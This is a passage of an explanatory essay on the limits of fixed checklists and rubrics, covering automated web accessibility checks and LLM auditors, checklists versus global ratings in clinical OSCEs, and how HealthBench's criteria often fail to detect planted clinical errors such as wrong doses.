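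Both figures can be right because some failures are far more common than others. A checkout page might have 19 labels in pale grey text and one pop-up that keyboard users can't leave. Software that detects only the pale text finds 19 of the 20 issues, or 95%, but identifies only one of the two criteria the page fails, or 50%. The pop-up stops keyboard users from buying anything, but neither percentage measures how much harm each barrier does.

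Deque's figure measures how much of the work software could do in a first audit. Its denominator is the issues that Deque's own tools and auditors recorded, so barriers that both missed don't count. The study also used only first-time audits. A site whose developers already fix everything the software reports would have a much lower percentage, because only issues that the software can't find would remain.

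Studies that count criteria report lower coverage, though they don't all use the same total. *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools* (Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson, 2025) tested tools on the websites of Swedish public bodies and found that together they covered about one sixth of the criteria. WAVE alone covers 13 of 86, but that total includes the strictest level, AAA, which Deque's total of 50 leaves out. In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, Roselli (2023) found almost seven and a half times as many issues by hand as the best free tool did, across three times as many criteria. He worked alone, nobody checked his work, and he conceded that he might have been overzealous.

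### Where automated checking does well

The tools are still worth using because they are cheap and fast, and a team can run them every time it changes its code. If an update to a template strips the labels from a form, the team can find out within minutes instead of at next year's audit. The better tools are also rarely wrong when they report a failure. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu et al., 2026) tested axe on 54 real web pages and found that 2.4% of its reports were false.

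Software is also the only realistic way to measure accessibility across the whole web, which is too large for any panel of auditors. The Web Almanac, a regular survey of websites, has tracked Lighthouse scores since 2019, and the median accessibility score passed 85 in 2025. The Almanac warns about Goodhart's law, however, and advises treating a score as a starting point. The UK government combined automated and human checks when it monitored public-sector sites in 2020 and 2021. According to the Central Digital and Data Office, a simplified test used mainly automated tools on a few pages, while a detailed test covered more pages and checked each against every relevant criterion.

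Low estimates of what the tools can do may also do harm. Deque argues that they discourage newcomers from automated testing and drive many towards overlays, add-on scripts that promise to make a site accessible. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but a team that fixes missing labels and low-contrast text still removes real barriers.

### Language models as auditors

A language model can read an image's description, look at the image and judge whether they match, which no fixed rule can do. If it can also operate a browser, it can try using the page with a keyboard. Mishra and colleagues tested both abilities against expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms, using 250 pairs of a page and a criterion. The experts had reported a failure in 78 pairs, and the researchers treated the other 172 as passes.

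| Method | Reported failures found (of 78) | Findings not in the experts' reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 | 3 | 90% |
| Model given a screenshot and the page's structure | 52 | 33 | 61% |
| Agents that operate the page | 67 | 53 | 56% |

The agents, each with instructions for one criterion, found nine of the ten failures that involved keyboard operation or keyboard traps, while the other two methods found none. This is the clearest gain in the study, but ten cases is few, and the researchers had used most of the pages while developing the agents.

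Some of the agents' 53 extra findings may be correct. An expert who doesn't mention a criterion may have found no problem, or may not have tested it on that page. Mishra and colleagues thought that 27 of the 53 might be real failures missing from the experts' reports. If all 27 were real, precision would be 78%. But they judged this from the agents' own reports, logs and screenshots, without inspecting the saved pages, and no independent expert has checked. Some behaviour that looks like a failure is harmless. For example, one of the agents' tools reported a possible keyboard trap when keyboard focus kept returning to the same control, which is sometimes correct for a selected radio button.

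In other tests, models have raised many false alarms. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) used 662 samples of web code, half with violations and half corrected by web development experts. A language-model checker caught 94% of the violations with a precision of 50%. Because half the samples had violations, a checker that flagged every sample would have had the same precision and caught every violation.

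Zhong and colleagues studied why three existing model-based checkers make mistakes. Most missed failures came from instructions that left out part of a criterion or from missing evidence, such as what happens when a user presses a key. Most false alarms came from incomplete evidence or from misreading the evidence or the rules. Switching models also changed one checker's share of false findings by up to 26.5 percentage points.

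They then built InterA11y, a system with 35 rubric items for ten success criteria. Each item covers one aspect of a criterion and specifies what evidence the model needs and how to decide. On 682 test cases, adding the new rubric items to an existing checker raised the share of failures it found from 31.0% to 64.2%. Splitting a criterion can therefore improve a judgment when the parts specify where to look. In the full system, letting the model operate the page cut the share of false findings from 26.7% to 9.4%. On 197 elements from real pages, the system found 79.0% of the failures that experts had identified, with a precision of 93.1%. The best earlier model-based checker found 44.4% of those failures.

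These results are good, but they don't show that a model can replace an auditor. InterA11y still missed nearly half of the keyboard and focus failures. The researchers highlighted the element for the experts to judge and named the criterion, so nobody tested the experts' skill at deciding where to look. Because the experts' judgments served as the answer key, neither study compared auditors with models on the same task, and a model that always agreed with the experts would still miss the problems they missed. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that many relied on automated assessment or expert inspection, while fewer involved users with disabilities.

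A model can also play a more modest role by assisting the auditor. *Towards Scalable Web Accessibility Audit with MLLMs as Copilots* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that helps auditors select representative pages and carry out the most laborious tasks.

### Scoring and promises in WCAG 3

W3C has been working on WCAG 3, the successor to its current accessibility guidelines, since 2017, and scoring has been one of the hardest parts. It published the first draft in January 2021, and in June it was still working through the many comments on the testing and conformance sections. *WCAG 3.0's Proposed Scoring Model* (Smashing Magazine, 2025) describes a flexible system in which scores would depend on how well disabled people can complete meaningful tasks, rather than on whether a page technically meets each requirement.

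The plan has since become more cautious. According to W3C's explainer of March 2026, the lowest level of conformance will require a product to meet every core requirement, so a good result on one can't offset a failure on another. Products will reach higher levels through supplemental requirements and "assertions", but the working group hasn't decided whether to count those with points, percentages or fixed sets. The March draft names the levels Bronze, Silver and Gold but doesn't yet set the portions needed, according to the consultancy ADA Compliance Pros. The September 2026 draft says that several years of work remain.

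That draft also splits the old image criterion. One core requirement is that text alternatives are available, and another is that they convey the equivalent purpose. Software can check the first much more easily than the second, but a product will have to meet both to reach even the lowest level.

An assertion is a documented claim that an organisation followed some procedure, such as training its staff or testing with users. For example, a broadcaster could assert that it tested its transcripts with people who need them and then fixed or mitigated the problems found. It would have to publish who is making the claim and when the testing took place. The draft only recommends keeping an internal record of how many people took part and what disabilities they had. Assertions can't replace a core requirement, but they give organisations credit for work that no inspection of a finished page could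 reveal. An outside tester, though, can check only that the statement is complete, so a broadcaster that tested with two people for an afternoon could publish the same claim as one that spent a year working with fifty.

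## How checklists in clinical examinations can miss expertise

Medical schools were turning expert judgment into checklists long before web accessibility rules existed. In the traditional clinical examination, a student examined a patient and senior doctors decided whether the student was good enough. The result could depend on how difficult the patient's case was and how strict the examiners were. Newble writes in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* that this kind of examination had serious limitations in validity and reliability, and that the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) became popular because it solved some of these problems.

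In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students rotate through timed stations and do one task at each, such as asking about a patient's symptoms, examining a joint or stitching a wound. Many stations have a simulated patient, trained to describe the same symptoms in the same way to every student. The examiner, or sometimes the simulated patient, marks each item on a checklist as done or not done. In *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025), Khan and Khan studied a college where students had six minutes at each of ten stations.

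The number of stations matters because doing well with one patient only weakly predicts doing well with the next. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* that correlations between a candidate's scores on different cases rarely exceed 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So part of the OSCE's advantage over the old examination comes from testing more cases, regardless of which form the examiner fills in.

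The main alternative to the checklist is a global rating, in which an expert scores the whole performance on a single scale, though many "global" forms ask for several broad ratings, such as efficiency or organisation. Examiners can use either form at the same station, so researchers have compared the two on the same performances.

### The studies that cast doubt on checklists

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of postgraduate training, on eight simulated operations. For each operation, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. The researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how consistently residents scored across the operations. It was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.85 for the global rating alone and 0.89 for the global rating that followed a checklist.

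The checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. The checklist scores therefore reflected experience but left out some of what the surgeons noticed. Some surgeons may have known which residents were senior and rated them higher. However, the pattern was very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operations' outcomes.

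*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians. Each interviewed two simulated patients at psychiatry stations. The physicians scored significantly higher than the clerks and residents on global ratings but significantly lower on the checklists. A school that used only the checklists would have concluded that doctors get worse at interviewing as they gain experience.

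### How a specialist can score below a student

The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer questions because they can infer some of the answers. In *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023), Mahmoud describes novices as collecting a lot of information without much structure, while experts respond to what they notice and skip less relevant steps. A checklist awards a point for each question, so it favours the novice's approach. Students who expect a checklist also tend to ask more questions.

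Suppose a simulated patient who often gets migraines comes in with a severe headache. She is holding the back of her head, has a sick bowl on her lap and has asked for dimmer lights. A student asks when the headache started, hears "this morning" and works through the standard questions. A specialist asks how long the pain took to reach its worst, and she says a few seconds. A headache that peaks that quickly can mean bleeding around the brain, so the specialist asks whether it feels like her usual migraines, whether her neck is stiff and whether she takes blood thinners, then orders an urgent scan.

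| Checklist item | Student | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the onset of the headache | Yes | Yes |
| Asks where it hurts | Yes | No |
| Asks about vomiting | Yes | No |
| Asks about sensitivity to light | Yes | No |
| Asks about neck stiffness | No | Yes |
| Asks about medicines | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about previous headaches | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about family history | Yes | No |
| Asks about sleep and stress | Yes | No |
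| Asks about alcohol and smoking | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **9 out of 10** | **4 out of 10** |

Three of the specialist's six missing points are for facts anyone in the room could see, and the other three are for questions that wouldn't have changed the decision to order a scan. Both candidates get a point for asking about onset, but only the specialist's question uncovered the danger.

Checklists are still defensible, because an examiner who doesn't hear a question about vomiting can't be sure whether the candidate noticed the bowl or forgot to ask. The checklist gives no credit either way, while a global rater has to guess and may be too generous to a confident candidate.

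This explanation also has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, videotaped 14 people at each of the same three levels of experience and classified everything they said. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts'. Checklists that count questions give no credit for the rest, which included empathic comments, information for the patient and summaries of what the patient had said. But only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to count and classify. Their results showed that experts talk somewhat differently, but not that experts left out questions because they had inferred the answers.

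### Checklists that did register experience

Wood and Pugh (2019) suspected that medical educators had generalised too far from the Hodges result, which came from two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

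This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during training. But Wood and Pugh tested only residents, so it doesn't rule out the reversal that Hodges and colleagues found among practising physicians. Perhaps checklist scores rise while trainees are learning what to ask, then fall once they know what they can leave out.

A Danish study did include fully trained specialists, and its checklist ranked them highest. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika had 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants make ultrasound recordings of the same healthy man's heart. An expert graded the recordings without knowing who had made them. Median checklist scores were 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants, out of a possible 440. The median global ratings, on a scale from 1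 to 5, were 1, 4 and 4. When a second expert graded ten of the recordings, agreement was 0.95 for the checklist total but only 0.61 for the global rating. (These figures are intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when raters give identical scores.)

But this checklist was a large collection of small quality ratings, not a list of things done or not done. For each image, the expert graded features such as the anatomical view and the machine settings from 1 to 5, with 0 for an image the doctor hadn't made. National guidelines also specified which images to record, so consultants couldn't take shortcuts. Some of the high agreement between experts depended on adding up the grades. When the researchers used each doctor's average grade instead of the total, agreement fell to 0.66, close to that for the global rating.

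Global ratings can be more reliable than checklists. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (2015), Read, Bell and colleagues had 12 raters score videos of 12 veterinary students on tasks such as stitching skin and putting a halter on a cow. Among raters experienced with OSCEs, reliability was 0.86 for global scales and 0.76 for checklists. Among those new to OSCEs, it was 0.70 and 0.42, so using a checklist evidently didn't make untrained raters reliable.

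Raters always completed the checklist first, which may have helped them with the global scale. *The Risks of Thoroughness* (1997) avoided this problem by using detailed checklists for 39 medical students and only a single global rating per station for another 57. According to Read and colleagues' summary, the global ratings were at least as reliable as the checklists.

They also found that, among the experienced raters, differences in severity accounted for about 16% of the variation in global scores, compared with 4% for checklist scores. If each student meets only one examiner at a station, a harsh examiner can lower their score more on a global scale than on a checklist.

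### Two examinations with very different results

Dankbaar and colleagues studied an emergency-care examination that Dutch residents had to pass before working in an emergency department. Each of 144 residents treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes while one rater watched. The rater marked whether each critical decision on a checklist, such as recognising a blocked airway, was correct and timely. The same rater then filled in a nine-item competency scale and gave an overall mark out of ten.

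The checklist scores correlated at 0.13 with the competency scale and 0.19 with the overall mark, while the scale and the overall mark correlated at 0.85. When eight raters independently scored videos of 22 residents, their agreement was 0.30 on whether decisions were correct, 0.39 on whether they were timely and 0.50 on the overall mark. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take four raters with the overall mark, five with the checklist's timeliness marks and 13 with its correctness marks. The actual examination used one rater, which isn't enough for either method.

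Follow-up discussions showed that the raters disagreed about which checklist items were relevant, probably because they came from different specialties. Such disagreement can begin when doctors write the items. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, a BMJ article, notes that doctors often disagree about what to include and how much weight to give each item.

The near-zero correlations probably overstate the difference between the methods. In three of the four scenarios, residents averaged at least 92% on the checklist, so their checklist scores varied too little to correlate strongly with the overall ratings. In the fourth, a patient in shock from blood loss, they averaged 40%, yet their overall ratings were about the same as in the other scenarios. Either that checklist was badly designed or the raters were too generous, and in both cases combining all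 four scenarios would lower the correlation. Scores on a separate written knowledge test slightly support the ratings. They had a correlation of 0.27 with the overall ratings and 0.14 with the checklist, though neither is strong.

Khan and Khan found much closer agreement in two examinations taken by 93 fourth-year students in Saudi Arabia. R² (the square of the correlation), which measures the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 across 20 stations. In the Dutch examination, the equivalent figure for the checklist and the overall mark was about 0.04. The lowest Saudi value came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98%, so again there was little variation to explain. In the second course, the two history-taking stations had values of 0.40 and 0.45, while the two on managing a patient's treatment had 0.74 and 0.87.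 The pattern was less clear in the first course, where one history-taking station reached 0.85.

Part of this agreement may arise because the same examiner gave both scores and wanted them to be consistent. An examiner who has just ticked nearly every box is unlikely to call the performance unsatisfactory. Mahmoud tried to limit this effect by telling examiners to enter their broader ratings before adding up the checklist, and also found a strong correlation, 0.86, among 71 final-year students. But all the students in each study were at the same stage of training, so neither study tested whether checklists penalise experts.

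Where the two scores disagree, Khan and Khan recommend using the checklist for pass-fail decisions and the global rating for borderline students. Their data don't justify that preference, because a low R² shows that the two scores differ but not which one is wrong.

### Which items language models grade well

Language models are best at grading items that reward thoroughness. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro transcripts of 12 students interviewing a simulated patient with chest pain. On 55 items about whether the student had obtained particular information, each model agreed with a physician with a kappa of 0.89. On 19 items about how students presented their assessment and plan to the patient, the kappas were 0.62 and 0.64. Both sets of items were binary,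 so the yes-no format alone doesn't explain the higher agreement on the first set.

A larger study found a similar gap with lower agreement overall. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, had 92 students interview a virtual patient by voice. A DeepSeek model and one of ten faculty members scored each interview, and their agreement was 0.54 for information gathering and 0.29 for communication. The faculty contributed to the disagreement, since differences in how severely they graded accounted for about half of the otherwise unexplained variation in their communication scores. Most students also scored near the maximum, which makes agreement look worse. Of more practical concern, the model gave relatively high scores to the weakest students, whom examiners most need to identify.

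Models did even worse when researchers asked for broad ratings instead of scores on individual checklist items. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (2026), Hirosawa and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro rate 40 Japanese transcripts on six aspects of performance. Agreement with two educators' joint ratings was 0.04 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.22 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But the educators' agreement with each other was only 0.14 before they discussed their scores, so the models had no stable standard to match.

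The contrast between factual and interpretive items doesn't appear in every study. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) tested four older models on a 28-item interview scale and found that they performed consistently across items. The models exactly matched the experts' consensus 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time.

A candidate can also lose marks for leaving the obvious unsaid when a model does the grading, as the specialist did with the headache checklist. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 graded reports by 96 students at a cardiology station and gave them, on average, 3.51 points less than human experts did. The researchers attributed the gap to GPT-4's literal reading of the checklist, which led it to reject implied conclusions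 and appropriate variations in medical language. They blamed how the items were written more than the model.

A transcript leaves out most of a physical skill, so grading one poses a different problem. *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) reports how GPT-4o graded 110 videos of laypeople performing chest compressions on a manikin. The model and human instructors agreed almost perfectly on visible steps such as calling for an ambulance, but poorly on whether the compressions were deep enough. On the four aspects of compression that sensors in the manikin measured, the instructors watching in person caught only 25% to 48% of inadequate performances. GPT-4o caught about 70% or more of them for depth and for letting the chest rise fully, but it also marked most of the correct performances on these two aspects as inadequate. It probably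 saw only one or two still frames per second, while people should make up to two compressions per second.

GPT-4o and the instructors agreed closely on hand position, yet GPT-4o recognised only 11% of the incorrect positions and the instructors missed more than half. Without the sensors to reveal these errors, the close agreement would have made hand position look like one of the model's successes.

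Medical schools have been cautious about using AI to grade students. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* (2026), a review of work since 2022, found that every grading system it covered was meant to support faculty rather than replace them, and that these systems had limited use in examinations that decide whether a student progresses.

### What the items lose, and when

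A tick doesn't record why a candidate asked a question, how well they asked it or what they did with the answer. Read and colleagues point out that a student who works quickly and a student who fumbles through repeated attempts can get the same ticks. With beginners this often does little harm, since a beginner who doesn't ask about allergies has probably forgotten to. The risk of missing expertise is greater when candidates know enough to take shortcuts and the task allows more than one good approach, as an interview does. It is smaller when guidelines prescribe every step, or when each item grades quality, as in the heart ultrasound study.

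Better checklist items can recover some of the loss. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with checklists of about 20 items for six simulated patients. Four clinicians then picked the items that helped distinguish between the possible diagnoses. In an examination of 155 fourth-year students, the shorter lists separated strong students from weak ones better, with average item discrimination rising from 0.28 to 0.42. Simulated patients also filled them in more accurately. Removing items didn't make the scores less dependable, and how well they generalised improved slightly, from 0.504 to 0.533.

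In the headache example, the checklist writers could keep only the items for asking how quickly the pain peaked, how it differs from previous headaches, and whether the neck is stiff. The specialist would then score 3 out of 3 and the student 0. The writers can choose these items because they invented the patient and know that the danger is a bleed. If nobody knew the diagnosis in advance, they would have to guess which questions would matter.

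*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and colleagues) describes a broader move from yes-no items towards key features and groups of related actions, which can carry different weights. Schools can also collect a global rating alongside the checklist and use the difference between the two to find faults. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015) develops measures that flag stations where they differ too much. An examiner can then work out whether the items or the raters caused the difference.

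## What fixed criteria fail to notice

Physicians who write criteria for an AI benchmark know what the patient has asked but can't know what mistakes future models will make, whereas examiners who invent a patient know in advance which questions will matter. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large and careful attempt to write criteria despite this limit.

### How HealthBench encodes physicians' judgment

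HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. Language models generated most of the conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that 262 physicians contributed to the benchmark over 11 months. They wrote 48,562 criteria, a median of 11 per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to every conversation where at least two thirds of the clinicians consulted thought them relevant.

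GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, checks each criterion in a separate request. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, as for the calendar assistant. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases they graded. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree among themselves.

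In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show how the criteria apply to an answer from their own company's medical assistant. The user is treating a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. The patient has already had factor replacement, an infusion of the missing clotting protein, but their blood pressure is still falling.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
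|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | No |

The answer earns −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, a single conversation can have a negative score, and only the average across conversations has a floor of 0. One of the first two criteria adds points for telling the user early to call for help, and the other deducts points for failing to do so. One early sentence with that advice would therefore add 20 points and raise the score to 0.68.

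A dose ten times too high is still a specific dose, so an answer that gives one might earn the last criterion's 8 points unless the grader knows the right dose and thinks to check it. If the grader accepts any dose, the criterion is presence-based, meaning an answer can meet it by including something, whether or not it is right.

Most of HealthBench's criteria describe things an answer should contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of them to Google's AI-written search summaries, and 70% of these described content to include rather than avoid. Of the five qualities the criteria measure, completeness has the largest share at 39%, followed by accuracy at 33%. Inspect Evals reports that physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored 0.13, while the best models of April 2025 scored 0.49. Those models may well have given better advice, but the gap also resembles the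 results of checklists on which experienced doctors scored below students. The score alone doesn't show whether the models gave better advice or just listed more.

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 companion to HealthBench, contains 525 tasks based on real questions from clinicians who want help with care decisions, with documents such as clinical notes, or with finding research. A group of 190 physicians in more than 50 countries wrote the tasks and criteria, and a newer model, GPT-5.4, does the grading. The rubrics average 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench, although some of those criteria combine several requirements.

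### One planted error, two scores

In *When Rubrics Fail*, a University of Oxford team tested whether scores on these benchmarks fall when an answer contains a clinical error. The team had o3, an OpenAI model, answer 500 HealthBench questions. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could fit each answer. Another model, which did not see the criteria, then planted one error and left the rest unchanged. Software checked that the edit was small, and a further model checked that the error was real, read naturally and could affect the patient's care. Finally, the benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered answers separately against the same criteria.

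The team asked five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist whether the errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers assessed each of 117 pairs of answers, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews they said the error could. One altered answer, about a child's ear infection, recommended aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children.

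The reviewers agreed less about errors that make a claim more persuasive without changing it. For example, an answer about hair transplants cited an invented study for a correct statistic. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

The most common result on every benchmark was a tie, in which the error did not change the score. The team also tested LiveMedBench, a regularly updated benchmark built from medical cases posted online.

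| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Paired AUROC combines these results into one figure by counting each tie as half a success:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

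The figure would be 1 if the original always scored higher, and 0.5 if the scores carried no information about the error. HealthBench's figure is not far above 0.5, and HealthBench Professional's is barely above it.

Even 31.1% probably overstates how often the criteria detected the error. In 11.2% of pairs, the answer with the error scored higher, and much of that is likely to be grading noise. When the team regraded all the HealthBench pairs with the same model, 13% changed between a win, a tie and a loss. If noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, the criteria detected about 20% of the errors (31.1 − 11.2), and the other apparent detections were due to chance.

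Other graders did slightly better. On a similar set of 2,039 pairs, the AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each scored the original higher in fewer than half of the pairs. Errors were easier to detect in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model, with an AUROC of 0.664, partly because its answers were less than half as long as o3's. So the scores were least sensitive to errors in long, otherwise good answers, which readers are most likely to trust.

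### Why wrong doses escape

The average hides large differences between types of error. The second column of this table shows the share of reviews in which the reviewer said the error could change diagnosis or management. The last column shows the share of altered answers where no criterion written for that conversation addressed the altered content.

| Planted error on HealthBench | Could change care | Score fell | No relevant criterion |
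|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: tells someone who needs care to wait | 100% | 73% | 24% |
| Treatment error: contradicts the medical evidence | 94% | 61% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication: suggests a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 47% |
| Over-triage: treats a minor problem as an emergency | 72% | 47% | 47% |
| Omission: leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 35% |
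| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation: applies a finding about one group to everyone | 67% | 20% | 64% |
| Dosage error: right drug, wrong amount or schedule | 100% | 20% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis: adds a condition without support | 72% | 19% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication: cites a study or guideline that doesn't exist | 50% | 19% | 95% |
| Overconfidence: presents a doubtful conclusion as certain | 67% | 18% | 79% |
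| Threshold error: right action, wrong cut-off | 100% | 16% | 88% |
| Failure to seek information (only six pairs) | 56% | 0% | 33% |

Every reviewer who saw a dosage or threshold error said it could change a patient's care, though this is a rough estimate because each type had only 18 reviews. Yet the score fell for only 20% of dosage errors and 16% of threshold errors, hardly more often than it rose.

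The last column explains most of this. A physician reading a message about chest pain can predict that a bad answer might tell the patient to wait, and write a criterion about calling for help. To guard against wrong numbers, the same physician would have to predict every drug, dose, blood pressure target and laboratory cut-off that a model might mention, and state the right value for each. An answer may contain dozens of claims, and changing a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85 alters only one of them.

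Individual criteria that concerned the altered dose or threshold helped, but not reliably. Their paired AUROC was 0.62 for doses and 0.64 for thresholds, compared with about 0.5 for the shared consensus criteria. One likely reason they weren't more reliable is that a criterion can concern a drug without naming the right dose, as the one about factor replacement does.

Adding more criteria is not enough either. HealthBench rubrics with more items produced fewer ties, but the AUROC hardly changed. Among pairs that didn't tie, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. Each extra criterion is another judgment that the grader can make differently for reasons unrelated to the error.

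The study doesn't show that a physician would have done better. The reviewers saw both versions with the altered text highlighted, but a doctor reading a single unmarked answer of several hundred words might also overlook a wrong number. Planted errors are also more isolated than natural ones. A model that can't dose a drug correctly may make other mistakes in the same answer, and some criterion may cover those. But if a model's only weakness were its numbers, that weakness would barely affect its HealthBench score.

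### Specific facts or broad questions

One option is to add a catch-all criterion. *Health-SCORE* lists criteria that developers can reuse for any question, such as whether an answer includes "unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice". That criterion covers a hundredfold overdose, provided the grader recognises it. Reusing a list is also much cheaper than hiring physicians to write new criteria for every conversation.

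Suppose a benchmark asks what causes type 1 diabetes. A generic criterion would be that the answer is factually correct, which a grader needs medical knowledge to judge. A specific criterion would be that the answer says the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. A grader can check this without already knowing the cause, but it covers only one fact.

The Oxford team measured this trade-off on 490 medical questions from MedHallu, a dataset that pairs each correct answer with a false but plausible one. They graded both answers to each question with three kinds of rubric and three models. The table gives the paired AUROC.

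| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 12 generic criteria for every question | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| About 8 broadly worded criteria per question | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| About 29 criteria per question, mostly naming facts | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With the generic criteria, the result depended heavily on the grader. On the hardest questions, Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, scored the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse. With specific facts to check, it did about as well overall as GPT-4.1 did with the generic list. Naming facts produced the improvement. When the team removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hardest questions fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Writing separate criteria for each question didn't help by itself, since GPT-4.1 did worse with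 the broadly worded ones in the middle row than with the generic list.

This experiment overstates the benefit of specific criteria, though, because the models that wrote them had access to the research abstract behind each correct answer and so knew which facts would matter. The physicians who wrote HealthBench didn't have that advantage, and the difference on HealthBench was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.61 for specific criteria that concerned the error and 0.54 for the shared ones.

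Shared criteria still caught some errors that nobody had predicted. For treatment errors and over-triage, they separated the two answers about as well as relevant specific criteria did, perhaps because a model can often identify an inappropriate treatment without specific guidance. They were useless for dose errors, and they made grading less consistent. The kappa between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.75 on specific criteria but only 0.31 on shared ones. A rubric therefore needs both kinds, and even then it will miss some errors.

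### Two attempted repairs

The team first tried adding a criterion, worth −7 points, for each of its 13 error types and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers again. With the new criteria, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the fabricated evidence, 86% of the over-triage and 62% of the treatment errors. It caught only 31% of the dosage errors and 17% of the threshold errors, because the criteria didn't include the correct doses and thresholds.

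The 91% turned out to mean very little. The researchers took 30 of the answers with invented studies and replaced those studies with real ones published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the 30 as fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It also flagged 8 of 10 real studies published before 2024. It was apparently reacting to unfamiliar citations, so a model that honestly cited recent research would lose points. Another new criterion, failure to seek information, flagged about 45% of the 500 original answers, and the researchers concluded that it was unusable.

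The second repair gave the grader evidence to check answers against. GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, searched Google for each one and judged whether the results supported it. The team tried this on 380 pairs that tied under the HealthBench criteria. The system picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the criteria had missed. It judged 94% of the dosage errors it picked out to be unsupported.

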